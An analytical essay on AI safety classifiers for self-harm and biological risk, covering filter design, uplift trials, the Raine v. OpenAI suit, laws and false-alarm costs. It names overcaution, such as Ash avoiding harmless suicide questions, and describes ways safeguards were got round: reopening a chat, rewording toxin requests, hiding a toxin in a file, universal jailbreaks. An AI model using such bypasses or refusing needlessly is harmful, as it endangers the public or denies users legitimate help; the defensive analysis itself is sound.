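A new chat normally starts without the old one's history, so signs of suicide risk can be lost. In a Common Sense Media review, Claude refused to give information about harmful substances after testers showed signs of suicidal thoughts in the same conversation. When they opened a new chat and asked again, they could get a detailed answer at once. Claude's memory feature carried over some information but had gaps on safety topics. The review gives examples but does not report how often this happened, and the models it covers, such as Opus 4.6, have since been superseded.

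OpenAI introduced safety summaries for this problem in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only if it becomes relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user wrote on Monday about wanting to die, the note could lead ChatGPT to treat an ambiguous question about medicines more carefully on Thursday.

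In OpenAI's tests, better policies and training increased safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases by 50% in long single conversations. When warning signs were spread across separate conversations, safe responses rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI gave no starting scores and didn't say whether these were relative increases or percentage points. Because the rate of safe responses can't exceed 100%, the model must previously have responded safely in at most two-thirds of the long conversations if the increase was relative, or at most half if it was in percentage points.

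The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary wrongly recorded that a novelist had discussed a personal suicide plan, the model might treat later questions about the novel as evidence of danger. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but those chats wouldn't show how the system treats people whose writing or work involves suicide.

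### The little evidence on classifiers

None of these scores shows how well companies' classifiers detect suicide risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published recall or precision for its self-harm classifier.

The main exception is the Ash audit, which included 80 cases that the app's classifier missed. The classifier uses a fast model with high recall, then a language model that checks what the first one flags. Both read only the user's messages. The clinicians who worked with Stamatis and colleagues didn't check the cases the classifier had caught in the same way, so the audit gives no recall figure for the classifier.

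In all but three of the missed cases, the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources, so a review of its replies alone would have made the safeguards look nearly perfect. Treating a test of the replies as a test of the classifier would therefore be misleading.

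## Whether each subject needs its own filter

OpenAI has not published a full argument for treating self-harm and biology separately, but its descriptions of the system suggest one:

1. True cases are rare, and missing one can be grave.
2. A cheap classifier can recognise the subject but not the violation.
3. It takes expert knowledge to draw the line between acceptable and dangerous content.
4. The right response differs from one subject to another.

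Therefore, each subject needs its own filter, written policy and reviewers.

A company could adopt any one of these without the others. For example, it could use one filter to cover all subjects and still pay virologists to write its biology policy.

### Low thresholds and cheap filters

Harmful content that is rare and serious justifies a low threshold and a second check of the flags, but it doesn't necessarily require a specialised filter. OpenAI's public moderation model scores three self-harm categories, and a developer can set a different threshold for each category. The same model could be used with a very low threshold for self-harm and a high one for harassment.

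The best argument for giving each subject its own filter is that general models aren't accurate enough. OpenAI's did poorly on self-harm instructions and has no biology category. But a company could fix both by training a better general model.

In biology, the subject is generally easier to recognise than a violation, because dangerous replies are usually full of biological terms. Exceptions include the toxin that Wintermute and colleagues hid in an attached file.

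With self-harm, the reply may reveal no more than the question. If someone is preparing for suicide but asks only how to rehome a cat, a helpful reply will explain how to rehome the cat, and a topic filter that checks only this exchange will find no mention of self-harm.

The filter can read the whole conversation instead. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads each message together with all the earlier ones, then sends possible risks to a reasoning model. However, this classifier looks for signs of risk, which is harder than recognising a topic. The argument for a topic filter that uses little compute is therefore weaker for self-harm than for biology.

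### Specialised and general classifiers compared

Three research teams have compared their own specialised classifiers with general ones. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a mental health crisis filter from the health company Verily, where most of the team work. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier for therapy-style chats on conversations in which psychologists played patients. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested BioSafe-Guard, a small biology classifier that blocks requests to design toxins.

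| Test | Classifier | Recall | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis messages, Verily's data | Verily (specialised) | 99.0% | 0.8% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 0.1% |
| | NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 24.4% |
| Crisis messages, NVIDIA's data | Verily (specialised) | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| | NVIDIA NeMo | 90.7% | 11.4% |
| Therapy-style chats | MindGuard 8B (specialised) | 90% (fixed) | 3.1% |
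| | Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% (fixed) | 6.6% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 90% (fixed) | 8.4% |
| Toxin-design requests | BioSafe-Guard (specialised) | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| | Llama Guard 3 8B | about 84% | 11.3% |
| | ShieldGemma 9B | about 25% | 9.3% |

The specialised classifier had the highest recall in every test that didn't hold recall constant. But OpenAI's 41.9% is partly due to Verily's choice of test data, which includes abuse, neglect and psychosis. OpenAI's model has no categories for some of these. On NVIDIA's data, which covers only suicide and self-harm, the gap shrinks to 10 percentage points.

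Even that gap may come partly from a lower threshold, since the Verily filter also raised somewhat more false alarms there, though the difference was not statistically significant. If 2% of messages were true cases, those error rates would give the Verily filter a precision of about 12% and OpenAI's model about 15%. The Verily filter is a general-purpose language model with detailed clinical instructions, so its results are better evidence for writing a specialised policy than for building a specialised model.

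Farinhas and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by comparing false alarms at the same recall. Their classifier raised fewer than half as many as either general model in the table. The test was small, though, with 1,134 user messages from 67 conversations. Only about 42 were unsafe, so one more miss would lower recall by more than two percentage points.

The biology result is the clearest of the three, although the task is narrow. Quan and colleagues trained BioSafe-Guard on just 600 prompts, starting from a model already trained on biomedical papers. They then trained an ordinary language model on the same prompts. The ordinary model caught 97.5% of the dangerous requests and blocked only 0.7% of the harmless ones about proteins. But when they used it to filter requests to Gemini 3 Flash, the system's score on a biology exam fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, presumably because the filter was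 blocking the exam questions. With BioSafe-Guard as the filter, the score was 93.2%.

So the biomedical training mattered, and a test limited to protein requests would have missed the difference.

Specialised classifiers can fail badly on text unlike their training data. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector trained on human-written text from sources such as social media. It did reasonably well on benchmarks, but false refusals made it almost unusable on open-ended conversations and AI-generated text. One remedy is to train on real mistakes. *OneShield* (2025) trains its self-harm detector on Reddit posts and records from its own system, including earlier false alarms.

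Mila, a Canadian AI institute, has made an even narrower filter, which it released with ROOST, a developer of open-source safety tools. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the filter checks only an AI model's replies, for encouragement of suicide or help with it. Its F1 score was 0.99 on synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a small handwritten set of indirect and coded cases. ROOST says the filter's recall on this subject is consistently higher than that of general classifiers.

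None of these comparisons shows whether the advantage comes from having a separate model or from training on suitable examples. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They built a system that sends each conversation to one or more of five specialised classifiers, and compared it with general classifiers trained on the same data. The task was to identify which of 15 kinds of harm each conversation contained.

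The best specialised system had an F1 score of 72.2%, and the best general classifier had 71.8%. That general classifier had scored 37.5% before it was trained on this data, so nearly all the improvement came from the examples.

On data from unfamiliar sources, the specialised system named the harm noticeably better, with a score of 53.1% against 46.4%. But when the task was just to tell safe from unsafe, the two approaches were almost tied, at 66.3% and 66.1%. (Separate classifiers do have a practical advantage, since a company can add one for a new subject without retraining the others.)

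### One reasoning model for every policy

If expert knowledge can be written down, one reasoning model could apply a psychologist's policy to self-harm and a virologist's policy to biology. OpenAI already uses one such model, Safety Reasoner, for both subjects. On this view, the company still needs experts in each subject but can use the same model to review both.

Training a model on one company's rules may make it worse at applying another's. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested the safety classifier Llama Guard on posts from the social network Bluesky. Giving it Bluesky's full policy improved its results, but it still did worse than the general model it was built from.

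A good policy does not guarantee good decisions. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists settle a set of rules for mental health chatbots. One rule required certain replies to include a crisis resource, such as a helpline. When Llama 3.3 70B was given the rules and used to judge replies directly, it marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as still needing one. Yet when the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55.

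They also tried having the model answer factual questions about each conversation, then using fixed rules to turn the answers into a verdict. This removed the contradiction but raised the rate of false crisis alarms to 48.1%, from 28.4% when the model judged directly. The system treated anything uncertain as dangerous, which probably explains much of the difference.

Small changes in wording had large effects too. After the team revised the rules and reworded the factual questions, the system blocked 16% of a set of borderline health prompts, up from 6%. The rule changes accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and the reworded questions accounted for the rest.

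Today's best models are well ahead of Llama 3.3 and may make fewer such mistakes, but someone who understands the subject still has to check how a model applies the policy. Even experts can find this difficult. When the two psychologists rated severity separately, they gave exactly the same rating to only 59 of 94 messages.

In biology, the reasoning model may also lack the knowledge to apply its policy. Quan and colleagues used specialised software to find protein sequences that looked like plausible toxins, then showed them to general language models. The best model recognised 17.5% of them. The researchers didn't test the software's predictions in a laboratory, but a reviewer that can't recognise toxins would struggle to apply a rule against designing them. This is a good reason to give the biology reviewer specialised tools, whether or not it is a separate model.

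### Whether better training makes filters redundant

Chat models have become much safer on both subjects. *K-Bench* (2026) tested 33 models on 200 simulated conversations, most of them about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The leading models scored above 95 for their overall handling of risk, though weaker models varied a lot in how well they explored the risk.

The change in biology is larger. OpenAI tested its models, without outer filters, on prompts designed to get severe biological content out of earlier versions. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% of these attacks, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2%. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

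But companies also serve cheaper models than their best one. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, resisted 81.3% of the attacks, and the still cheaper Luna resisted 73.0%. Refusals can also depend on the wording of a request. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the toxin requests from Quan and colleagues, but when it was given a set of 50 reworded requests, 52% of its answers contained a sequence that passed the software's tests for a plausible toxin. BioSafe-Guard's detection rate also fell on requests with hidden intent, but only to 92%.

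*Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that five general models, now old, gave inappropriate or harmful replies in a non-negligible share of crisis conversations, especially those about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. In a separate test, Farinhas and colleagues added their smaller classifier to the chat model GLM-4.6, and the share of simulated crises that got no safety response fell from 25.1% to 7.6%. The strongest general classifier reduced that share much less.

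A specialised chatbot can also reduce harm without relying entirely on a filter. Stamatis and colleagues tested one, Ash, with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. They found potentially harmful content in 6.2% of its replies, compared with 18% to 52% for six general models. But Ash avoids many harmless questions about suicide, so its lower rate may partly reflect general caution.

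If training keeps improving, filters will have fewer failures to catch and may eventually not be worth their false alarms. To train the chat model, the company would still need a separate policy for each subject and experts to check the results.

### Different responses to different dangers

Farinhas and colleagues explain why a clinician responds differently to self-harm and to threats against others. With a suicidal patient, the clinician assesses the risk and they work together on a safety plan. A credible threat to someone else may create a legal duty to protect that person, and suspected child abuse may have to be reported. A system that labelled all three only as "unsafe" could not select the right response.

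Still, this requires only separate labels, which one classifier can provide. MindGuard itself sorts messages into safe, self-harm and harm to others. The design in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* uses the same three labels and, once it confirms a risk, gives the chat model guidance for that kind of risk.

A separate self-harm filter wouldn't be enough anyway, because suicidal feelings and requests for instructions also need different responses.

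### Other subjects with the same problems

The argument applies to cybersecurity about as well as it does to biology. Code that exploits a security flaw can help an attacker break in or help a defender prove that the flaw is real, and deciding which uses to allow takes expertise. OpenAI uses the same two-stage monitor design for both subjects but has separate rules and trusted-access programmes for each. The biology programme is for vetted organisations, while the cybersecurity programme is also open to applications from individual security researchers.

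OpenAI groups chemistry with biology and restricts help with modifying toxins and scaling up certain processes. The grouping is convenient because the risks overlap, but a virologist may know little about industrial chemistry. One filter can cover both subjects even if the company needs different experts to write the rules.

Known child abuse images, by contrast, need neither a topic filter nor a reasoning model, because copies are easy to recognise. Once a specialist has confirmed that an image is illegal, a company can store a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and automatically block matching copies. New images have no stored hash, so a classifier or a person still has to judge them.

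Eating disorders show how hard it is to decide where a subject ends. *OneShield* and OpenAI's moderation service count them as self-harm, but the Verily filter has a separate category for them. Under the rules tested by Lyu and colleagues, a chatbot must not give numerical targets or affirm the behaviour in conversations about self-harm or disordered eating. It must always provide a crisis resource when the conversation is about self-harm, but when it is about disordered eating, the chatbot must do so only if there are other signs of a crisis.

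Threats of violence are also hard to detect for similar reasons to self-harm, since both can become clear only over a long conversation and both are easy to confuse with fiction or anger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers assess flagged activity in context. However, an imminent and credible threat to others leads to a police report, while a risk of self-harm leads to an offer of support.

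Moderation also needs expertise in less obviously dangerous fields. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. The paper's classifier for finance, medicine and law beat a leading general one by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. General language models labelled the training data and domain experts annotated the test set, so a company may not need experts to label every example.

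The need for expertise and the differences in response are the main reasons for specialised treatment, and they support separate policies and reviewers. Checking in stages makes sense because the content is rare, serious and recognisable with little computation. The case for a separate filter depends on whether it performs better than a well-trained general one, which the evidence suggests more strongly for biology than for self-harm. Cybersecurity and chemical weapons fit the four premises about as well as biology does, and threats of violence fit them about as well as self-harm does. OpenAI named biology and self-harm only as examples of where it uses the design.

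## What a missed case costs in each field

When a filter misses a dangerous biology request, harm almost never follows. Most people who ask for restricted detail don't want to hurt anyone, and most of those who do would fail to. The worry is that a rare miss could contribute to an epidemic. Missed self-harm cases are far more common, and each usually concerns one person, who may act within the hour.

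### A small chance of very many deaths

The argument for strictness in biology is about expected cost. For one missed conversation, the expected number of deaths is roughly

a × u × N,

where a is the chance that the user intends an attack, u is how much the reply raises that person's chance of success, and N is the number of people a successful attack would kill.

Suppose that one missed biology conversation in 10,000 involves a real attacker, that the reply raises the attacker's chance of success by one in 100,000, and that a successful attack kills 10 million people. That is 0.01 expected deaths per miss. Suppose also that one missed self-harm conversation in 10,000 ends in a death that a good response would have prevented, which is 0.0001 expected deaths per miss. With these invented numbers, a missed biology conversation causes 100 times as many expected deaths as a missed self-harm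 conversation.

Missed self-harm cases can still lead to more deaths overall if there are many more of them. With 1,000 misses a year in biology and a million in self-harm, the expected totals are 10 deaths and 100. The comparison also depends heavily on u, the increase in the attacker's chance of success due to the reply. If u is only one in 10 million, a miss in either field leads to the same expected number of deaths.

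No experiment could measure u that precisely, but researchers can test whether AI makes a novice much more likely to succeed at laboratory work. Two studies have tried something close to that.

### What novices managed with AI

The larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

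Because the models ran without safety classifiers, the trial gives a rough idea of what novices could gain if a filter missed everything for two months, at least with the models of that time.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate the researchers planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success rate on the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
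| Actual success rate on cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the core tasks, but only nine people finished them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

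The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests a modest benefit.

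The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models and more practised users might overcome some of these obstacles. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

In the other study, OpenAI's 2025 quiz for the ChatGPT agent, access to the agent made little difference to the scores. Thirty-eight people took the toxin quiz without the agent and 48 with it. For the bacterium quiz, 48 people went without the agent and 33 had it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 percentage points on the toxin quiz.

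Given the published margins of error, the agent's true effect on quiz scores could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15 for the toxin, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 for the bacterium. The evidence against a large effect is therefore borderline for the toxin and stronger for the bacterium. Unlike in the laboratory trial, the agent's safeguards were on, so the result doesn't show whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or withheld it.

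### Why the companies tightened their safeguards

Neither study found a large effect, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their leading models as dangerous in biology. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" risk level. A month later, OpenAI applied that level to the ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

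Seven outside experts who tested that agent without its safeguards thought it would most help graduate students and other people with laboratory experience. It still gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

The 2026 decisions are based on stronger results, but still not on attempted attacks. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored 56% on a set of virology questions, while virologists who answered such questions averaged 22%. On the fourth test it scored 41%, below the warning level of 54%. OpenAI treats Astra as High on this evidence but says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

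The laboratory trial is a reason to be careful with such scores. Hong and colleagues chose models partly because they did well on tests of this kind, but the novices using them still struggled.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. The company treats Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Claude Fable 5, as past the first threshold and close to the second.

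Anthropic's strongest evidence on the second threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the six teams included plant disease specialists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than all the specialist teams. The graders estimated that such plans would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

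All six teams used the model, so the exercise suggests that specialist training gave little advantage once people had the model. Apart from the graders' estimate of the time saved, the exercise doesn't measure how much the model helped, and six teams is a very small sample. In another exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic judged that its safeguards left the risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible". It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. In its apps, requests that trigger them go to an older Claude model. Anthropic reached a similar verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. It also applies the first threshold's protections to some less capable models, including Claude Opus 5. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that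 the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on exercises with human participants, which are slow to repeat for each new model.

Overall, there is stronger evidence that AI speeds up skilled people than that it turns novices into competent attackers. This is only partly reassuring, because skilled attackers are presumably much rarer than novices but would each need less help.

### One leaked reply and a repeatable failure

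If an attacker needs weeks or months of help, as OpenAI assumes, a single reply that the filter misses usually matters little. A method that gets past the filter every time matters much more, because the attacker can use it at every step and share it with others.

Suppose an attacker needs 40 pieces of restricted help, and the system misses 5% of such requests at random. Each block carries a 1% chance that the company closes the account. The attacker will need about 800 requests on average, and has only about a one in a thousand chance of getting all 40 answers before losing the account. An attacker with a method that always gets past the system needs only 40 requests and is never blocked.

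Two filters with the same recall can carry very different risks. One may miss a random 5% of dangerous requests, while the other misses only those in a particular disguise, which happen to make up 5% of the test set. The second filter is much more dangerous once somebody discovers the disguise.

This is why OpenAI made universal jailbreaks the main focus of its work on the ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. It pays selected outside researchers to look for a single technique that works on several steps in a row, and it has a team to fix whatever they find. For Astra, the company also runs a test that the model passes only if it withstands all of a set number of attacks.

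This reasoning is weaker for an expert who is stuck on one problem and needs only one good answer. A leaked answer about a step that an attacker can't skip could matter a great deal. The assumption that planning takes weeks or months may also be going out of date. If a model can cut 40 days of planning to two, an attacker may need fewer conversations, leaving less evidence for reviewers to find in the account's history.

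### If an attacker can download a model instead

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no company filters the conversation. In the tests described earlier, SecureBio found one that answered nearly all the dangerous and dual-use questions. Critics can reasonably ask what a filter on ChatGPT or Claude achieves if an attacker can use an open-weight model instead.

The objection is right about part of the harm from a missed case. In the formula above, u should measure how much the missed reply adds to what the attacker could get elsewhere. If a free model would have given the same answer, the miss does no additional harm, and a false alarm on the same question protects nobody. So a company has little reason to block biology that open models already explain well.

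But the objection doesn't apply to abilities that only the strongest closed models have, which are the abilities that led Anthropic to add its new classifiers. Some attackers will also lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves, although renting a server is not difficult.

If open models trail closed ones by a year, a filter on a new closed model keeps its most dangerous help out of easy reach for only about a year. Whether that delay is worth the false alarms depends on whether other defences improve in that time, for example through better screening of DNA orders or faster vaccine development. Because this protection is temporary, it makes more sense to review the list of blocked topics regularly than to have no filter.

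### Many misses, one person at a time

About 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, so a self-harm classifier that missed only 5% of them would miss 60,000 people.

Most of those misses would do no harm if the chat model replied well by itself. If ChatGPT made up for its classifier's misses as often as Ash did (77 of 80 cases), about 2,250 of the 60,000 would get neither a flag nor a referral. The two services are too different for this to be an estimate, but it shows that the serious misses are those where the classifier and the chat model both fail on the same person.

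Review may come too late to correct such a miss. It is also hard to know which deaths a better response would have prevented. The threshold rule counts only the harm a flag would have prevented, and people can disagree completely about how much that was in any one case. The best-known lawsuit on the subject centres on that disagreement.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers.

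The complaint is unusual because it gives figures from OpenAI's own moderation system. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint says the system followed the conversations in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also says that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times.

If those figures are right, the system detected the danger. Even a threshold of 0.9, which is very high for a subject this serious, would have produced 23 flags, and a threshold of 0.5 would have produced 181. But no threshold could help if flags led to no action. The family says OpenAI was able to stop dangerous conversations and send them to human reviewers, but did neither.

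The complaint also describes a failure to detect risk. On the day he died, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph connected with his plan. According to Courthouse News, his parents say OpenAI's moderation tool scored it at 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier conversations made its meaning clear. Such an image, like an ambiguous final message, can be judged reliably only with the conversation around it. The 377 flagged messages, by contrast, were detected but needed a better response.

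OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in a November 2025 court filing that Adam's full chat history showed otherwise, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI blamed "misuse" of the service and pointed to its terms, which bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and bar anyone from using it to discuss suicide or self-harm.

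OpenAI's defence is that the chatbot told the user to seek help more than 100 times. This supports part of the family's account, because the chatbot had presumably detected the danger each time. The two sides dispute whether repeating that advice was an adequate response, and whether a stronger one would have changed the outcome.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published the account of its safeguards cited earlier, which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam Raine. OpenAI admitted two weaknesses. The first, underestimating severity, is a failure of the classifier, which may recognise the subject but score it too low to act on. The second is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. This is a failure of the chat model, and a separate check on its replies might catch it.

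According to the same account, human reviewers saw conversations in which a user planned to harm someone else, but OpenAI described no similar review for users at risk of suicide. Even a perfect self-harm classifier would have had no person to alert. OpenAI has since added safety notifications that send some flags to parents.

In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to accuse OpenAI of relaxing, in the months before Adam's death, the safeguards that would have kept ChatGPT out of conversations about self-harm (TIME, 2025). The family's lawyers now allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could increase the damages. If they are right, part of the harm came from a policy that the system applied correctly, so better detection would not have prevented it.

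No court has decided the Raines' suit. In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court combined it with 11 others for joint handling, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI said it expected more suits to join them, and asked people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant facts. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge was appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, so a verdict may be a long way off.

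A federal judge has refused to pause a separate suit over a murder-suicide while the California cases proceed. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company that tracks the two risks separately may therefore also create separate records of what it knew about each.

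### What the law charges for a miss

Legislators have begun to introduce legal penalties in both fields. Two state laws deal with suicide and self-harm in companion chatbots, which are, broadly, systems that act as a friend or partner. For biology, the main rules are California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

| Law | Main duty | Possible cost of a violation | Status |
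| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm that refers users to crisis services | $1,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, in suits by injured people | In force since January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
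| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, sought by the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including biological ones | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

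None of these laws fines a company simply because its filter missed a case. The two laws on AI companions require a protocol, so an operator that has a reasonable one and follows it may comply even if it misses some users. A company could also argue that a general assistant such as ChatGPT is not a companion.

Anthropic has published a protocol for Claude that covers most of what the California law requires, as well as some cases that the automatic system misses. If a user or an outsider reports a concern that the system did not flag, staff follow an internal procedure to judge how specific and imminent the risk is.

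From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These counts won't show how many referrals operators should have made, because a service with few referrals may have few users at risk or a poor classifier.

SB 53 is even further from setting a penalty for a single missed case. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. One leaked answer about a virus would rarely come near that. But the law penalises a company that breaks its own published framework. Anthropic's framework uses the two biology thresholds described above, so it could be fined for dropping a safeguard it had promised, even if nobody was hurt.

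A $1 million fine is tiny compared with the damage from an epidemic, which no company could pay for in full, so it gives a company too little reason to prevent one. In self-harm cases, courts can award a family damages that bear some relation to its loss, and a company facing many such suits has a direct financial reason to miss fewer cases. The law therefore gives companies a stronger incentive to prevent self-harm than to prevent an epidemic, which is rarer but would harm more people. The EU's percentage fine is the main exception, since it grows with the size of the company.

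Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted in suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The states are suing over what OpenAI said about its safeguards as well as how they performed, so a missed case may cost a company more if it has told the public that its system would catch such cases.

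## What a false alarm costs in each field

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how the service responds to the flag. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a scene in which a character considers suicide, and the classifier flags it. The novelist loses a second or two if the service shows a helpline banner, but the same mistake may bring officers to the door if the service calls the police.

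Each response therefore needs its own threshold under Elkan's rule. The ratios (r) in this table are invented. Each is how many times as bad a missed case is as a false alarm, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + r).

| Response to a self-harm flag | What a wrongly flagged person may lose | r | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpline banner | A moment's attention | 999 | 0.1% |
| Change of tone, or a direct question | An ordinary conversation | 199 | 0.5% |
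| Refusal | The answer | 19 | 5% |
| Message to a parent or friend | Privacy and trust | 4 | 20% |
| Call to the police | Privacy, and possibly liberty or safety | 1 | 50% |

When a company considers a stronger response, it should count only the harm that response would prevent beyond what a milder one would. If a caring reply would have kept someone safe, sending the police prevents no further harm, even if the flag was correct.

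### A banner that fiction can set off

Anthropic's self-harm classifier flags fiction as well as real suicidal thoughts, but it triggers the least disruptive response, an offer of support. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it.

Several features limit the harm of a false alarm. Users can dismiss the banner, and using or ignoring the resources doesn't affect their accounts. Anthropic doesn't send conversations to the helplines or to Koko, the nonprofit that provides the safety plan.

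Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. This spares the novelist a new banner with every paragraph, but a false alarm can also prevent a needed banner from appearing later. If the novelist stops writing after an hour and admits to feeling suicidal, they will have to rely on Claude's reply or their memory of the first banner.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the classifier's precision, but the banner would probably be worthwhile even if it were only 1%. The main risk is that people who see too many irrelevant banners will learn to ignore them.

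### When the reply changes

A change of tone does more harm because it affects the conversation itself. Someone who wanted to talk about a bad week may get a generic reply. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health, and some described scripted safety replies as a rejection when they were most vulnerable. The sample is small and consists of people who had chosen to use chatbots this way, so it can't show how common the reaction is.

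Anthropic tests whether Claude, in long conversations, offers resources without being overbearing and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. A model that put a hotline number in every reply should do badly on such a test, though it would score well on a simple count of crisis referrals.

A refusal also withholds information from people with good reasons to ask. A nurse may need facts about overdoses, and a bereaved parent may want to understand how a child died. One cautious system, Ash, avoided nearly all very-low-risk questions about suicide. Refusals can also hurt the people the filter is meant to protect. Someone who asks about a method should not get instructions, but even a correct flag does little good if the conversation ends there.

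### Telling someone else

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people its users followed and alerted the users when somebody seemed distressed. The people being scanned had not agreed to this. Critics pointed out that a stalker could use the alerts as easily as a friend, and that people might stop writing about their mental health. The charity suspended the app after nine days.

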